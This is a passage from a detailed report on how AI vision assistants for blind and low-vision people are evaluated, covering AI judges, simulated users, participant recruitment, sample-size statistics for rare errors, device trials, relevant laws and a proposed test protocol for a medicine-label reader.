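Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve the judges by giving them a checklist of faults, along with tools for detecting objects and estimating distances. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on single faults by 2.4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the set of videos. Other models then rewrote answers using feedback from either the original or the improved judge.

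Two blind or low-vision people each compared 20 pairs of these rewritten answers. They preferred the version based on the improved judge's feedback in 27 of the 40 comparisons and the other version in seven, with six ties. They rated whether the answers seemed clear, helpful, safe and easy to act on, but the researchers didn't ask them to verify the visual content. Their preference for the new version doesn't show that it was more accurate, since blind listeners often find false answers plausible.

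Models newer than GPT-5.4 may be better judges. Developers can check this by inserting known faults into their own system's answers and counting how many the judge finds. Even if a judge found every fault, it would only replace the marking, and developers would still need to test the system with blind users.

### A language model as the follower

Simulated users go further than AI judges because they replace the person who receives the answer. Zhao, Wang and Li (2025), who were later among the researchers behind *VIABLE*, used one to train a navigation assistant in *LaF-GRPO*. To avoid costly trials with visually impaired people, they had a language model that can't process images play the person following the assistant's directions.

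The assistant receives a picture of the street, the pedestrian's position and the next point on the route, and writes an instruction. The follower converts this into a direction on a clock face, a distance and a yes or no for whether the instruction warns of a hazard. A program then compares these with the same three items for a reference instruction. The reward is

r = 0.4 × direction + 0.4 × distance + 0.2 × hazard warning,

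where each item counts as 1 if it matches exactly and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference is "turn to 1 o'clock and walk two metres, with a railing on your left", an instruction with the right direction and a warning but a distance of three metres gets 0.6.

During training, the assistant writes eight instructions for the same scene. The program subtracts the average reward from each instruction's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four instructions get 1 and four get 0.6, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the first four score +1 and the others −1. Training then makes instructions like the first four more likely. The full reward also includes points for the correct format and for wording similar to the reference.

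This method can teach an assistant to state a direction and distance clearly. But the follower only reads the instruction, so it can't veer off course, mishear a number over traffic or take a longer step than expected. It also can't detect a mistake in the reference, because the reward depends on matching it.

Visually impaired people had little or no part in producing the reference instructions. The scenes come from a driving simulator. Three AI models wrote draft instructions, a fourth combined them, and two annotators, whom the paper doesn't describe as visually impaired, corrected the combined version. Zhao, Wang and Li nevertheless call the process a "human-in-the-loop navigation simulation".

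The simulated follower made little difference to accuracy. The assistant trained with it gave correct instructions 68.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for one trained with only the other two rewards. GPT-4o rated the new instructions better in 58.3 per cent of comparisons, but that is one AI model's assessment of training by another. No visually impaired person followed the instructions in the main experiments, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that the instructions are practical in the real world.

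### Can a model imitate someone with low vision?

In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for people with low vision. Forty people with low vision described up to 25 images and answered six multiple-choice questions about each, such as how many people were in the picture. On average, they got 60.4 per cent right, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to answer as each participant would.

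When told only to play someone with a visual impairment, GPT-4o still answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly. Its answers matched the participants' 59 per cent of the time, and adding a person's diagnosis or a detailed account of their sight didn't improve this. It would have matched them about as often by ignoring the role and answering every question correctly, because the participants were right about 60 per cent of the time.

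Agreement rose to 70 per cent at best, when the prompt included both information about the person's sight and an example of their answers. Natalie and colleagues conclude that such simulations should complement research with users, not replace it. The improvement also required real answers from the person, so someone with low vision still had to take part.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) simulated poor sight in 14 models in two ways, by blurring the photograph and by showing a clear one and telling the model how poor its eyesight was. Blurring made every model worse at naming the object, and in seven models the loss was about as large as in people. Telling the model had no effect on any of the 14. At the strongest blur, sighted people could only guess, but models told that they had equally poor sight still named 84 to 98 per cent of the objects.

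In another test, Chen used published measurements from 56 people with low vision. The models received each person's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and the size of the smallest letters the person could identify on an eye chart, then had to predict the smallest print in which that person could read a sentence. The leading models mostly repeated the letter size. But people with macular disease may be able to identify single letters and still be unable to read a sentence of the same size, and the models predicted that these people could read smaller print than they could.

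No model did better than assuming that the two sizes were equal, which was wrong by about one and a half lines on an eye chart. Filtering the image to match each person's sight gave roughly the right average in most models, but it predicted individual results less accurately than that assumption did. So a filter may help a designer notice that a sign is too faint for many people, but it can't show whether a particular person could read it.

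These tests mostly concern what people can see for themselves, not how they use an assistant, but they matter for developers who simulate users with partial sight. If a simulated user could see more than a real one, it would need less help, so the assistant might seem adequate when it isn't.

Restricting what a model can do doesn't make it behave like a blind person either. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, had an AI agent attempt 60 everyday computer tasks. It completed 78.3 per cent of them normally, 41.7 per cent when it could use only the keyboard and 28.3 per cent with a magnified view. Compared with recordings of eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people, the agent didn't reproduce the details of how people use assistive technology. Some of the blind and low-vision people, for example, used shortcuts and tried another method when the first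 one failed. Taking away the agent's mouse is rather like blindfolding a sighted volunteer, because it removes an ability without adding the skills that replace it.

### What substitutes can do before blind people take part

The best argument for substitutes is that they help developers remove obvious faults before blind people spend time on a system or take risks with it. The survey by Natalie and colleagues took participants 70 minutes on average. It would be wrong to use that much of a blind person's time to discover that an app crashes, or to ask them to approach a staircase with a device that has never detected one.

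Finding some faults doesn't require experience of sight loss. Zandi and colleagues describe a belt that confused its testers when several motors vibrated at once in crowded places. Five of the ten testers were blindfolded, and a sighted colleague could probably have noticed the problem in an office corridor. An AI judge can flag suspicious answers for a person to check, and a simulated user can reject an instruction that gives no direction.

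Models can also help identify what to test. The leading models in Chen's study were poor at acting as if their sight were blurred, but when he asked them to estimate how much accuracy people would lose to blur, their estimates were 80 to 98 per cent of the actual loss. Similarly, Beckefeld and Detjen's tool uses simulation to show designers which steps of a task might be difficult under stated assumptions. They don't treat its output as a prediction of how anyone would behave.

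When a substitute finds a broken strap or a missing warning, the team can fix it. Developers should be more cautious about dropping a feature because a substitute failed with it. A blindfolded volunteer may get lost with directions that an experienced cane user could follow. If the difficulty might come from the substitute's lack of skill, a blind person needs to try the feature before the team decides whether to drop it.

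Chen proposes four checks for using a simulated viewer. Researchers should compare it with people who have the condition and with a simple rule based on the same facts. They should also look at individual people and items as well as averages, and keep the model's estimates about people separate from its own answers. The first check requires disabled participants, so a team can't show that a substitute is good enough without involving some of the people it is meant to replace.

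## Why are blind people left out, and how many participants would be enough?

Blind participants are hard to recruit, but many teams find a dozen. Researchers who can publish based on a benchmark score alone have little reason to try. A dozen people are enough to find most of the common problems with an assistant, but far too few to show that a dangerous error is rare.

### A small and scattered population

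*Review of Quantitative Empirical Evaluations of Technology for People with Visual Impairments* (Brulé, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2020) examined 178 papers from leading venues in human-computer interaction. The papers contain 243 evaluations that measured outcomes such as errors or the time a task took. Only 31 papers mentioned any difficulty running the study, most often the small number of available participants. This count probably understates the problem, because a team that found no participants would have had no evaluation to publish.

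Brulé and colleagues cite estimates that 0.2 to 3 per cent of people in Western Europe and North America have a visual impairment, and that about 7 per cent of visually impaired people are blind. By these figures, a city of a million has between 140 and 2,100 blind people, most of them over 50. Any further requirement reduces the number who can take part. One team in Pakistan, for example, struggled to find blind people highly proficient in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics.

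Sighted participants are much easier to find than blind ones. *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021) recruited 90 sighted readers through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The study found its 30 blind readers through friends and a call on Twitter, and paid them $50 an hour because people with their screen-reader skills were hard to find. *Toward Inclusion and Accessibility in Visualization Research* (2022) reports that recruiting disabled participants took much longer than expected, and that many of those found through social media dropped out.

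Organisations of blind people can help researchers find participants. The National Federation of the Blind's *Research Program* reviews requests from researchers who want to recruit through it. *Paid Research Opportunities for NFB National Convention Attendees*, a message forwarded by Andrews (2025), told people going to the federation's convention in New Orleans about several paid studies they could join there. *Conducting VR User Studies with People with Vision/Hearing Impairments* (2025) recommends working with charities, contacting possible participants early and including someone from the intended group on the research team. A team that starts looking for blind testers only after finishing its prototype may run out of time.

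Payment is a modest cost for most projects. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) paid 14 blind and low-vision people $20 an hour to test an audio and touch map, in sessions averaging two hours, which comes to about $560. The federation's *Blind Users Innovating and Leading Design (BUILD) study opportunity* offered $130 for two to three hours, which would come to $1,820 for 14 people. Sending payments can be harder than funding them. *I Don't Want My Mental Health App To Give Me Mental Health* (2026) accepted only people in the United States, partly to avoid complications with international payments.

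### Ethics approval and inaccessible forms

Universities usually require an ethics committee to review research with people, and the work involved depends on the risk. For *InSight* (2026), 21 visually impaired people walked unfamiliar streets with a navigation app and crossed at traffic lights, and the team obtained formal approval. The mental health study used a survey and interviews, and its university's board marked it exempt, a category for low-risk research. A test on stored public photographs often needs no approval, so leaving out users saves this step too. Published studies can't show how often approval is the obstacle, because a study that a committee stopped would not have been published.

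Blind people may also be excluded before a test begins because a screen reader can't read the consent form or other paperwork. For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer, researchers had to make the recruitment material, consent form, installation, instructions and surveys work with screen readers. Speech is a simpler solution for some of these materials. The *Touvigation* team read the consent form and questionnaires aloud and took spoken answers. In *The Barriers to Online Clothing Websites for Visually Impaired People* (2023), participants could give recorded spoken consent instead of filling in a form.

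Long sessions are another burden. Laboratory evaluations in the review by Brulé and colleagues lasted 89 minutes on average and up to six hours, although they cite advice to stay under an hour to avoid fatigue. Some researchers also struggled to schedule sessions because participants had to travel. Brulé and colleagues suggest that studies could be easier to run in people's own surroundings, at times that suit them.

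### Asking the same people again

Because the pool is small, researchers often return to the same volunteers. *AccessShare* (2024) recruited partly from a list of participants in the laboratory's earlier studies. Eight of the 18 people who tested *NaviNote* (2026), a system for leaving and hearing notes about places, had already taken part in the research that shaped it. *Participant Recruitment in Accessibility Research* (May, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) lists overburdening certain participants among the field's concerns, along with fair pay, verifying eligibility, and samples that don't reflect the community's diversity.

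The evidence is also weaker when the same people take part in many studies. Ten studies with 12 participants each may involve far fewer than 120 different people, and regular volunteers are likely to be more skilled with new technology than most users. But people who return can say whether a team fixed the problems they complained about.

Participants tend to be younger than the population they represent. The median age of visually impaired participants in the review by Brulé and colleagues was about 38. In *InSight*, the average was 29 and the oldest participant was 49. One exception is *Navigation beyond Wayfinding* (2026), in which nine people aged 50 to 75 tested a guiding robot.

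Older people are also more likely to have other impairments, but only six of the 243 evaluations mentioned participants with any. Some researchers exclude such people deliberately. The clothing study, for example, did so to keep hearing or physical impairments from affecting the results. Excluding them makes the results easier to interpret, but the results may not apply to a typical older user, who may also have trouble hearing the app.

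### When is it reasonable to test without users?

Research fields differ in how often they test with people. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (Mack and colleagues, 2021) found user studies in 94 per cent of 506 accessibility papers from CHI and ASSETS, two conferences on human-computer interaction. In the sample of AI-based aids that Ahmadi and colleagues drew from the wider literature, the figure was 27 per cent. As with touch graphics, part of the reason is probably what reviewers expect, since computer-vision researchers can publish on a benchmark score alone. The two sets of papers also differ in subject.

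In *Representing users in accessibility research*, Sears and Hanson (2012) argued that accessibility studies still failed to include appropriate users and that the field had to raise its expectations. The low participation in later work on AI vision assistants suggests that much of that research hasn't made the change they wanted.

There is a good argument for leaving blind users out of some studies. To find out only whether a new method reads curved labels better than the old one, a researcher can test both on stored photographs. Other teams can then build the method into products and test those with users. Asking blind volunteers to evaluate every improvement would also take up the time of a group that researchers already approach too often.

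This argument doesn't hold when a paper claims that the system helps blind people. Researchers can show that a system reads 95 per cent of a set of labels by testing it on those labels, but to support the claim that it lets blind people identify their medicines, they need to observe blind people using it.

All 646 papers that Gamage and colleagues reviewed stated that they aimed to help blind or low-vision people, but stating that aim isn't the same as claiming to have achieved it. Some of the papers without participants may therefore be sound research on a component. The problem arises when an abstract or press release says that the work helps blind or low-vision people, rather than that it could.

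When venues expect user studies, researchers may include sighted people to get enough participants. Brulé and colleagues found two evaluations that did this to help reach statistical significance. They advise reviewers not to reject a paper just because it has few participants, and suggest detailed qualitative analysis when the numbers are too small for statistics.

### How many people usually take part?

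The typical study has about 12 participants. That was the median, including sighted people, across the 243 evaluations that Brulé and colleagues examined. Mack and colleagues found a median of 13 blind or low-vision participants in 208 papers. Zandi and colleagues confirmed that five navigation studies had blind or low-vision participants, and the median for those five was 12. Recent studies are similar in size. *Touvigation* had 12 people in its main test, *NaviNote* had 18, and *InSight* had 21, only three of whom were blind.

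These numbers seem to depend partly on custom. The researchers who tested the audio and touch map justified their 14 participants by noting that earlier studies of accessible maps had similar numbers. That shows 14 is a normal number, but whether it is enough depends on what the study is for.

Studies are usually short as well. Only four of the 243 evaluations lasted more than four days, and none lasted more than two weeks. Zandi and colleagues describe a rare exception, in which 12 blind and visually impaired volunteers used a pair of smart glasses for seven months.

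### How many people does it take to find a problem?

Suppose a problem affects a proportion p of users. The chance that one randomly chosen participant doesn't run into it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n participants does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem affects one user in ten (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one of five participants will encounter it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

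| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 12 participants | 29 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 87% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten | 41% | 72% | 95% |
| One in 100 | 5% | 11% | 25% |

A typical study with 12 people will therefore find nearly all the problems that affect a third of users and most of those that affect a tenth, so even a very small test is worthwhile. Before the main *NaviNote* study, four blind and low-vision people tried the system. The team then fixed bugs and reduced the distance at which safety notes played from 2 metres to 1.5.

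The formula assumes that participants are a random sample of users, which they rarely are. *InSight*, with 21 participants, had an 89 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects one in ten users, whether or not they are blind. For a problem that affects one in ten blind users and nobody else, the chance was only 27 per cent, because only three of the participants were blind.

The researchers also have to recognise the problem when it occurs, which for a misread label means checking the answer themselves.

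### How many uses does it take to show that an error is rare?

Showing that an error is rare takes much more data than finding it once. Suppose people use an assistant n times to read medicine doses, and a researcher who checks every answer finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

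(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no errors in 300 independent uses, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

Uses by the same person usually aren't independent. Someone who holds the phone too close will probably do so every time, and an app that misreads one person's brand of tablets may misread it every morning. A standard correction divides the number of uses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses per person and ρ is the correlation between uses by the same person. With 20 people, 15 uses each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.1, or 2.4. The 300 uses provide as much information as 125 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 3/125, or 2.4 per cent.

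| People | Uses per person | Total uses | Effective number of uses | Upper limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | 3.9% |

A limit of 2.4 per cent is not reassuring for medicines. Someone who checked one dose a day could get about nine wrong answers a year, even though the study found none. If the study relied on participants to report errors and they noticed only half, the limit would double to 4.8 per cent.

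Running the study longer helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of uses can never exceed ten times the number of people, so 20 people can never bring the limit below 1.5 per cent, however often they use the assistant. The same applies to the smart glasses in the seven-month study, which reportedly avoided all collisions. Zandi and colleagues warn that this result needs scrutiny because it came from controlled conditions. Even without that concern, if the correlation was 0.1, 12 volunteers could not bring the limit below 2.5 per cent, or one collision in 40 encounters with an obstacle.

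A small user study can therefore reveal failures and show that they are common, but it can't show that they are rare. In the VisionPal field study, 26 per cent of the 468 answers contained false information. With the same assumed correlation, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 19 to 33 per cent. The true interval is probably wider, because six participants asked half of the questions, but 20 people were enough to show that the app often made mistakes.

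To show that an error occurs in fewer than one use in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 independent uses without an error. If each person contributes 15 uses, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, they would need 7,200 uses by 480 people. The largest of the 243 evaluations that Brulé and colleagues examined had 453 participants.

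## What does a sound evaluation look like, and does anyone require it?

A sound evaluation compares what blind people do with and without an assistant, preferably in daily life, and has somebody other than the user check the outcome. A few studies come close, most of them on devices that warn of obstacles. The main laws that might apply to AI vision assistants don't specifically require makers to test their products with blind people, and companies publish little about the tests they run.

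### A home trial with a silent control

The best-designed evaluation so far is a trial of a collision-warning device by Pundlik and colleagues, published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in 2021. According to Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable Devices Can Reduce Collision Risk in Blind and Visually Impaired People* (2021), a wide-angle camera on the strap of a small backpack films the wearer's surroundings. A computer in the bag uses the movement of objects in the picture to work out which ones the wearer is about to hit, and ignores objects that are close but not in the way. The wearer has a wristband on each arm, and the one nearer the obstacle vibrates, or both do if it is straight ahead.

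After training, thirty-one blind and visually impaired adults took the device home for about a month and kept using their canes or guide dogs. The device switched at random between an active mode, in which its wristbands vibrated to warn of hazards, and a silent mode, in which it still filmed and detected hazards but the wristbands didn't vibrate.

Silent mode worked like a placebo in a drug trial, because everything stayed the same except the warnings. If the researchers had instead compared the device with a month without it, they would have had no video in which to count collisions. People may also walk differently when they carry a bag and know that a camera is filming them.

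The researchers didn't tell participants when the mode would change and warned them that the prototype might miss some situations. A quiet period could therefore mean silent mode, a missed obstacle or a clear path. Participants could still tell that the device was active whenever they felt a vibration.

Two reviewers counted collisions by watching the video of each possible collision the device had detected, without knowing which mode the device was in. They decided whether the hazard was real and whether the person touched it. The main result was the number of contacts per 100 real hazards per hour. Adjusting for the number of hazards stops a mode from looking worse just because it was on in a crowded street.

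Shaw (2021), in *Electronic Warning System for the Visually Impaired*, reports that the trial produced 368 hours of walking video. The median rate was 33 per cent lower in active mode (9.3) than in silent mode (13.8). The hospital reports a 37 per cent drop, probably because the researchers compared each participant's own two rates rather than the medians.

The warnings may have helped most where collisions were frequent. The upper quartile of participants' collision rates fell from 24.3 in silent mode to 14.9 in active mode, while the lower quartile hardly changed (6.9 and 6.6). Six participants reported eight minor incidents, in which they brushed against something, and nobody reported a serious one.

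The trial's reviewers checked only hazards that the device had detected, so the result doesn't include collisions with things it missed. Suppose the device detects 80 per cent of hazards and its warnings prevent 37 per cent of the contacts with those. If people without warnings would be equally likely to hit detected and missed hazards, the device prevents about 30 per cent of all contacts (0.8 × 0.37). To measure the reduction in all contacts, reviewers would also have to watch a sample of the remaining video.

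McGwin and Owsley wrote in a commentary, reported by Physician's Weekly, that to their knowledge this was the first such study in everyday settings. They also noted that it mixed blind participants with people who had varying amounts of sight. The hospital that ran the trial holds the patent on the device, so a second trial by an independent team would be valuable.

Collisions suit this kind of trial because they are common. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* (2026) cites a survey of more than 300 blind and visually impaired people, 13 per cent of whom said they injured their heads at least once a month, so a month of video will contain plenty of collisions. Harm from a misread medicine label is probably much rarer, and a trial of the same size might not record any.

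### Longer studies and newer devices

For an app that answers questions, researchers can use a crossover design, in which each person spends one period with the assistant and one without, in random order. This compares each participant only with themselves, so the trial needs fewer people. A silent mode wouldn't work, because users would notice that the app wasn't answering.

*The Usefulness of a Wearable Electronic Vision Enhancement System*, a 2025 trial, used this design to test a headset that enhances the picture for people with age-related macular degeneration. Participants spent six weeks at home with the headset and their existing aids, and six weeks with only their existing aids. The researchers published their plan before recruiting anyone, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. After one participant fainted early on, they excluded people with balance disorders,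 heart disease or uncontrolled high blood pressure, although they couldn't attribute the fainting directly to the headset. The precaution was sensible, but it makes the results less applicable to older users, who often have these conditions.

A crossover design assumes that the device has no effect after the person stops using it. That is reasonable for a headset that enlarges the picture, but less so for an assistant that tells someone which oven button is which. They might still remember the buttons in the period without the assistant, which would make its benefit look smaller than it was.

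Some devices can record without helping, which makes the two periods more alike. *A Smart Service System for Spatial Intelligence and Onboard Navigation*, a 2023 trial plan from Thailand, describes a wearable that only logs the person's location in its passive phase and adds directions in its active phase. Twenty blind and low-vision people were to spend 15 days in each phase, half starting with the active one.

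Gao and others' 2025 study of smart glasses lasted seven months, the longest evaluation among the 22 navigation systems that Zandi and colleagues compared. The glasses combine video with depth measurements and warn the wearer by sound and touch in under 320 milliseconds, in which time someone walking would cover about 30 centimetres. The battery lasts about 11 hours.

Seven months is long enough to find out whether people keep wearing the glasses and whether the glasses develop a fault. But the perfect score for avoiding obstacles is hard to interpret, because Zandi and colleagues describe the study as real-world use in one place and refer to controlled conditions in another. If the score came from an obstacle course, the length of the study doesn't make it stronger evidence. The study would also need to compare the glasses with the same people's usual aids to show how many of those obstacles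 they would have avoided without the glasses.

Newer studies do compare assistants with the aids blind people already use, though in short sessions. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* (2026) describes Mobilio, an app that uses the phone's camera to find a walkable path and beeps to steer the user along it. The engineers first surveyed more than 100 blind or low-vision people, who wanted reliable directions, continuous guidance along pavements and obstacle detection. Fourteen people from a centre for the blind then walked two routes with a cane and Google Maps, and again with a cane and Mobilio. With Mobilio, they finished the outdoor route about 13 per cent faster and touched about 41 per cent fewer obstacles indoors.

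This is a good example of involving users at both the start and the end of a project. The comparison with Google Maps is fairer outdoors than indoors, however. Google Maps gives directions but doesn't warn of obstacles, so the indoor result mostly shows that some warning is better than none. A comparison with another obstacle detector would have been a harder test.

Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, tested commercial glasses that announce obstacles and their distance with 29 blind students, aged 10 to 20, at two schools in India. Using the glasses with a cane, rather than a cane alone, reduced average collisions from 4.3 to 2.0 on a 100-metre indoor route and from 1.6 to 0.6 on a 410-metre outdoor route, but the students took 11 per cent longer indoors and 8 per cent longer outdoors.

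Several details make these results less convincing. The students seem to have walked the indoor route with only the cane first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also appear to have counted contact by the cane as a collision, although canes are supposed to touch obstacles. A second measure, which recorded only whether a student hit an obstacle at all, rose outdoors from an average of 0.1 to 0.6 with the glasses. Gogate and colleagues don't explain why the two measures changed in opposite directions. A trial needs one definition of a collision, fixed in advance, and video would let others check the count.

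The amount of training matters as well. In 2025, Physics World reported on a camera headset from Shanghai whose users walked faster with training, until their speed was comparable to their speed with a cane. A one-hour test would have underestimated the device, while a test with expert users would overestimate how well a beginner could use it.

Head-to-head tests of products are even rarer. Zandi and colleagues describe one in which five participants had to find and reach for objects. They took 126 seconds on average with Meta AI on Ray-Ban Meta glasses and 53 seconds with a detector that ran locally on smart glasses. Five people are too few to rank the two systems, but the study shows how much time a single wrong direction can waste. In one trial, Meta AI sent a participant to the wrong side of the room for about four minutes.

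### What companies disclose

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, contains one of the fuller accounts of testing with blind people. A system card describes a model's risks and how its developer tested it. Be My Eyes tried its new assistant, Be My AI, with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people from March to August 2023, and the group grew to 16,000 by September. Testers complained that the assistant made errors confidently, and one said it had mentioned an item that wasn't on the menu.

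According to the card, hallucinations became noticeably less frequent and less severe during the test. OpenAI didn't say how often they happened before or after. Be My Eyes also warned people not to use the assistant to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. The warnings were sensible, but without an error rate, users couldn't judge the risk of ignoring them. Many of the blind and low-vision people in Garg and colleagues' later survey said they would rely on AI alone for a medicine label.

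Google has since publicised how many testers helped develop Guided Vision, but someone deciding whether to trust it to read a label needs to know how often it was wrong. A brief search in December 2026 found no published error rates from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Be My Eyes for their current products on blind people's own tasks. The companies may well have such figures, since they can test at a larger scale than university researchers can.

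System cards wouldn't fill this gap even if every developer included blind testers. A card describes a model, but an assistant also has a camera, written instructions and a voice, so two apps running the same model can have different error rates. The researchers who studied Be My AI didn't know whether Be My Eyes had added its own instructions, so they couldn't tell whether some faults came from the model or the app. A useful disclosure would have to include the app's version and its model, who took part in the testing, what they were trying to do, and how often the answers were wrong or missing.

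Outside reviewers can at least check which safety features a product has. According to an article in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, covered in *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), the major commercial systems lack both hazard interrupts, which cut off the device's speech to warn of a danger, and reliability cues, which show the user how far to trust each answer.

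In a user test, the tester could check for a hazard interrupt by asking the device to read a long sign and then walking towards a padded obstacle while it is speaking. Researchers could test a reliability cue by comparing people's judgements with and without it. A cue that is often wrong could make a product less safe.

### What the law requires

The laws most likely to matter are the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the European Accessibility Act, the EU's AI Act and the rules on medical devices.

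| Law | Does it cover AI vision assistants? | Does it require testing with disabled people? |
|---|---|---|
| UN disability convention, Article 4(3) | Only government decisions about them | No, but governments must consult disabled people |
| European Accessibility Act | It covers phones and online shops, but doesn't list assistants | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but most would have few duties | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | If the maker intends the product to compensate for a disability | Not in every case |
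| US medical-device rules | If the maker intends it as an aid for people with impaired vision | Usually not before sale |

Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their organisations, in decisions that concern them. The duty could apply when a public health service chooses which assistant to supply, but it doesn't bind the company that makes the assistant. The EU and all its member states have ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it.

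The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers a list of products and services that includes phones, computers, e-readers, consumer banking and online shopping. Smart glasses might count as computers or communication equipment, but an app that describes photographs isn't on the list. People must be able to use the listed products without sight. Manufacturers can assess this themselves, and the Act doesn't require them to recruit blind testers.

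Even a strict accessibility law wouldn't ensure correct answers. An app can have labelled buttons, work with a screen reader and still misread the dose on a medicine label. Accessibility rules are better suited to faults such as the one in ChatGPT, which was that screen readers couldn't read out its safety warning.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, but don't include AI that helps someone read their post. An assistant that infers people's emotions from their faces might qualify, and so would one that is a medical device requiring assessment by an outside body before sale. The maker of a high-risk assistant would have to test it against measures chosen in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance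 for the specific groups it is meant for. For a product aimed at blind people, this could lead to published error rates, but the maker might still calculate them from stored photographs. For other systems, the Act only encourages voluntary codes on matters such as accessibility and involving the people affected.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to requiring a user test. Its definition of a medical device includes software whose maker intends it to compensate for a disability. Makers must evaluate clinical evidence and consider disabled users' abilities when they reduce the risk of mistakes. But they can sometimes rely on existing evidence, and for the lowest-risk devices they can declare that they comply without an outside assessment. Software that reads medicine labels might fall into a higher-risk class, because people would use its output to decide on treatment.

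The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category called "electronic vision aid" for devices that turn images into sound or touch for people with impaired vision. These devices are in the lowest risk class, and makers don't have to submit them for review before sale. If a device runs on software, makers must check that it meets its users' needs, but the rule doesn't specify blind testers. FDA usability guidance recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each main user group, but this isn't binding. The collision-warning device may have faced closer attention, because its registration, copied on trials.co, lists it as FDA-regulated and the researchers hoped to apply for approval.

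Both sets of medical rules depend on what the maker says the product is for. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant and advises against using it for health decisions may therefore avoid the rules, even if thousands of blind people read their medicine labels with it. A small company that sells its product as a medicine-label reader for blind people would probably have to provide more evidence.

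Researchers have paid little attention to these rules. Zandi and colleagues reviewed 108 studies, and none explained how its design met the European Accessibility Act or the Americans with Disabilities Act. None specified what the system's makers guaranteed if it failed, although a missed obstacle could injure someone. Most of these systems were prototypes, which don't have to meet the rules for products on sale. But a team that ignores the rules until its prototype is finished may have to repeat its tests.

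### A protocol for a medicine-label reader

Suppose a company wants to sell an app that reads medicine labels to blind and low-vision people. The proposed protocol below combines the best features of the studies above. The participant numbers are suggestions, except in the third stage, where they come from the sample-size calculation for showing that an error is rare.

| Stage | Who takes part | What the team measures |
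|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirement gathering | 20 blind and low-vision people, plus pharmacists | Which facts people need, how often, in what conditions, and how harmful each mistake would be |
| 2. Early design | 8 blind and low-vision people | Whether they can find the label with the camera and repeat the answer correctly |
| 3. Test on photographs | 480 blind and low-vision photographers | Dangerous errors, other errors, and right and wrong abstentions |
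| 4. Supervised test | 30 blind and low-vision people | Completed tasks, time, number of photographs, and share of errors noticed |
| 5. Home trial | 60 blind and low-vision people | Intended medication mistakes, with and without the app |
| 6. Release | An independent safety group with blind members | Whether the results meet limits set before stage 3 |
| 7. Monitoring | Users who agree to share readings | Dangerous errors in a random sample, complaints, and reasons for giving up |

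To gather requirements, participants wear camera glasses for a week and record every time they need information about a medicine. *Design considerations for the ideal low vision aid* used such glasses to study everyday tasks in general. Its participants also said aloud what they were trying to do and how difficult it was, and recorded tasks even when they already had a way to manage them. Doing the same for the label reader would show how people tell their medicines apart now, perhaps with rubber bands, braille or a pharmacist's help, and so what the app has to improve on.

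The group should include older people, people with partial sight and people who take several medicines. At least one member should be deafblind and use a braille display. The group and the pharmacists decide together which errors count as dangerous. These would probably include giving the wrong medicine name, strength, dose or timing, and leaving out a serious warning.

Early in the design, the team tries different wordings in a Wizard of Oz test, with a pharmacist in another room playing the app. Participants hear an answer and then say in their own words what they would take and when. If someone hears "two tablets, twice a day" and says they would take two a day in total, the team changes the wording, even though the answer was correct.

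For the photograph test, each of the 480 people takes 15 photographs of medicine packs at home, in their usual light and with their own phone. Many of the packs are sent to them by post, with harmless contents, so that the team knows exactly what each label says. If the app makes no dangerous errors on all 7,200 photographs, the team can be reasonably confident that the true rate of such errors is below one in 1,000 for packs and photographs like these.

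The team reports the results separately for boxes, bottles, tubes and blister packs, and for blurred and clear photographs. It also runs each photograph through the app several times to check that the answers are consistent. When a photograph doesn't show the dose, the app should explain how to move the camera. Declining to read a legible dose counts as a failure, though not a dangerous one.

Testing on photographs is the only affordable way to show that dangerous errors are rare. It can't show what people do with the answers, so the next two stages test that.

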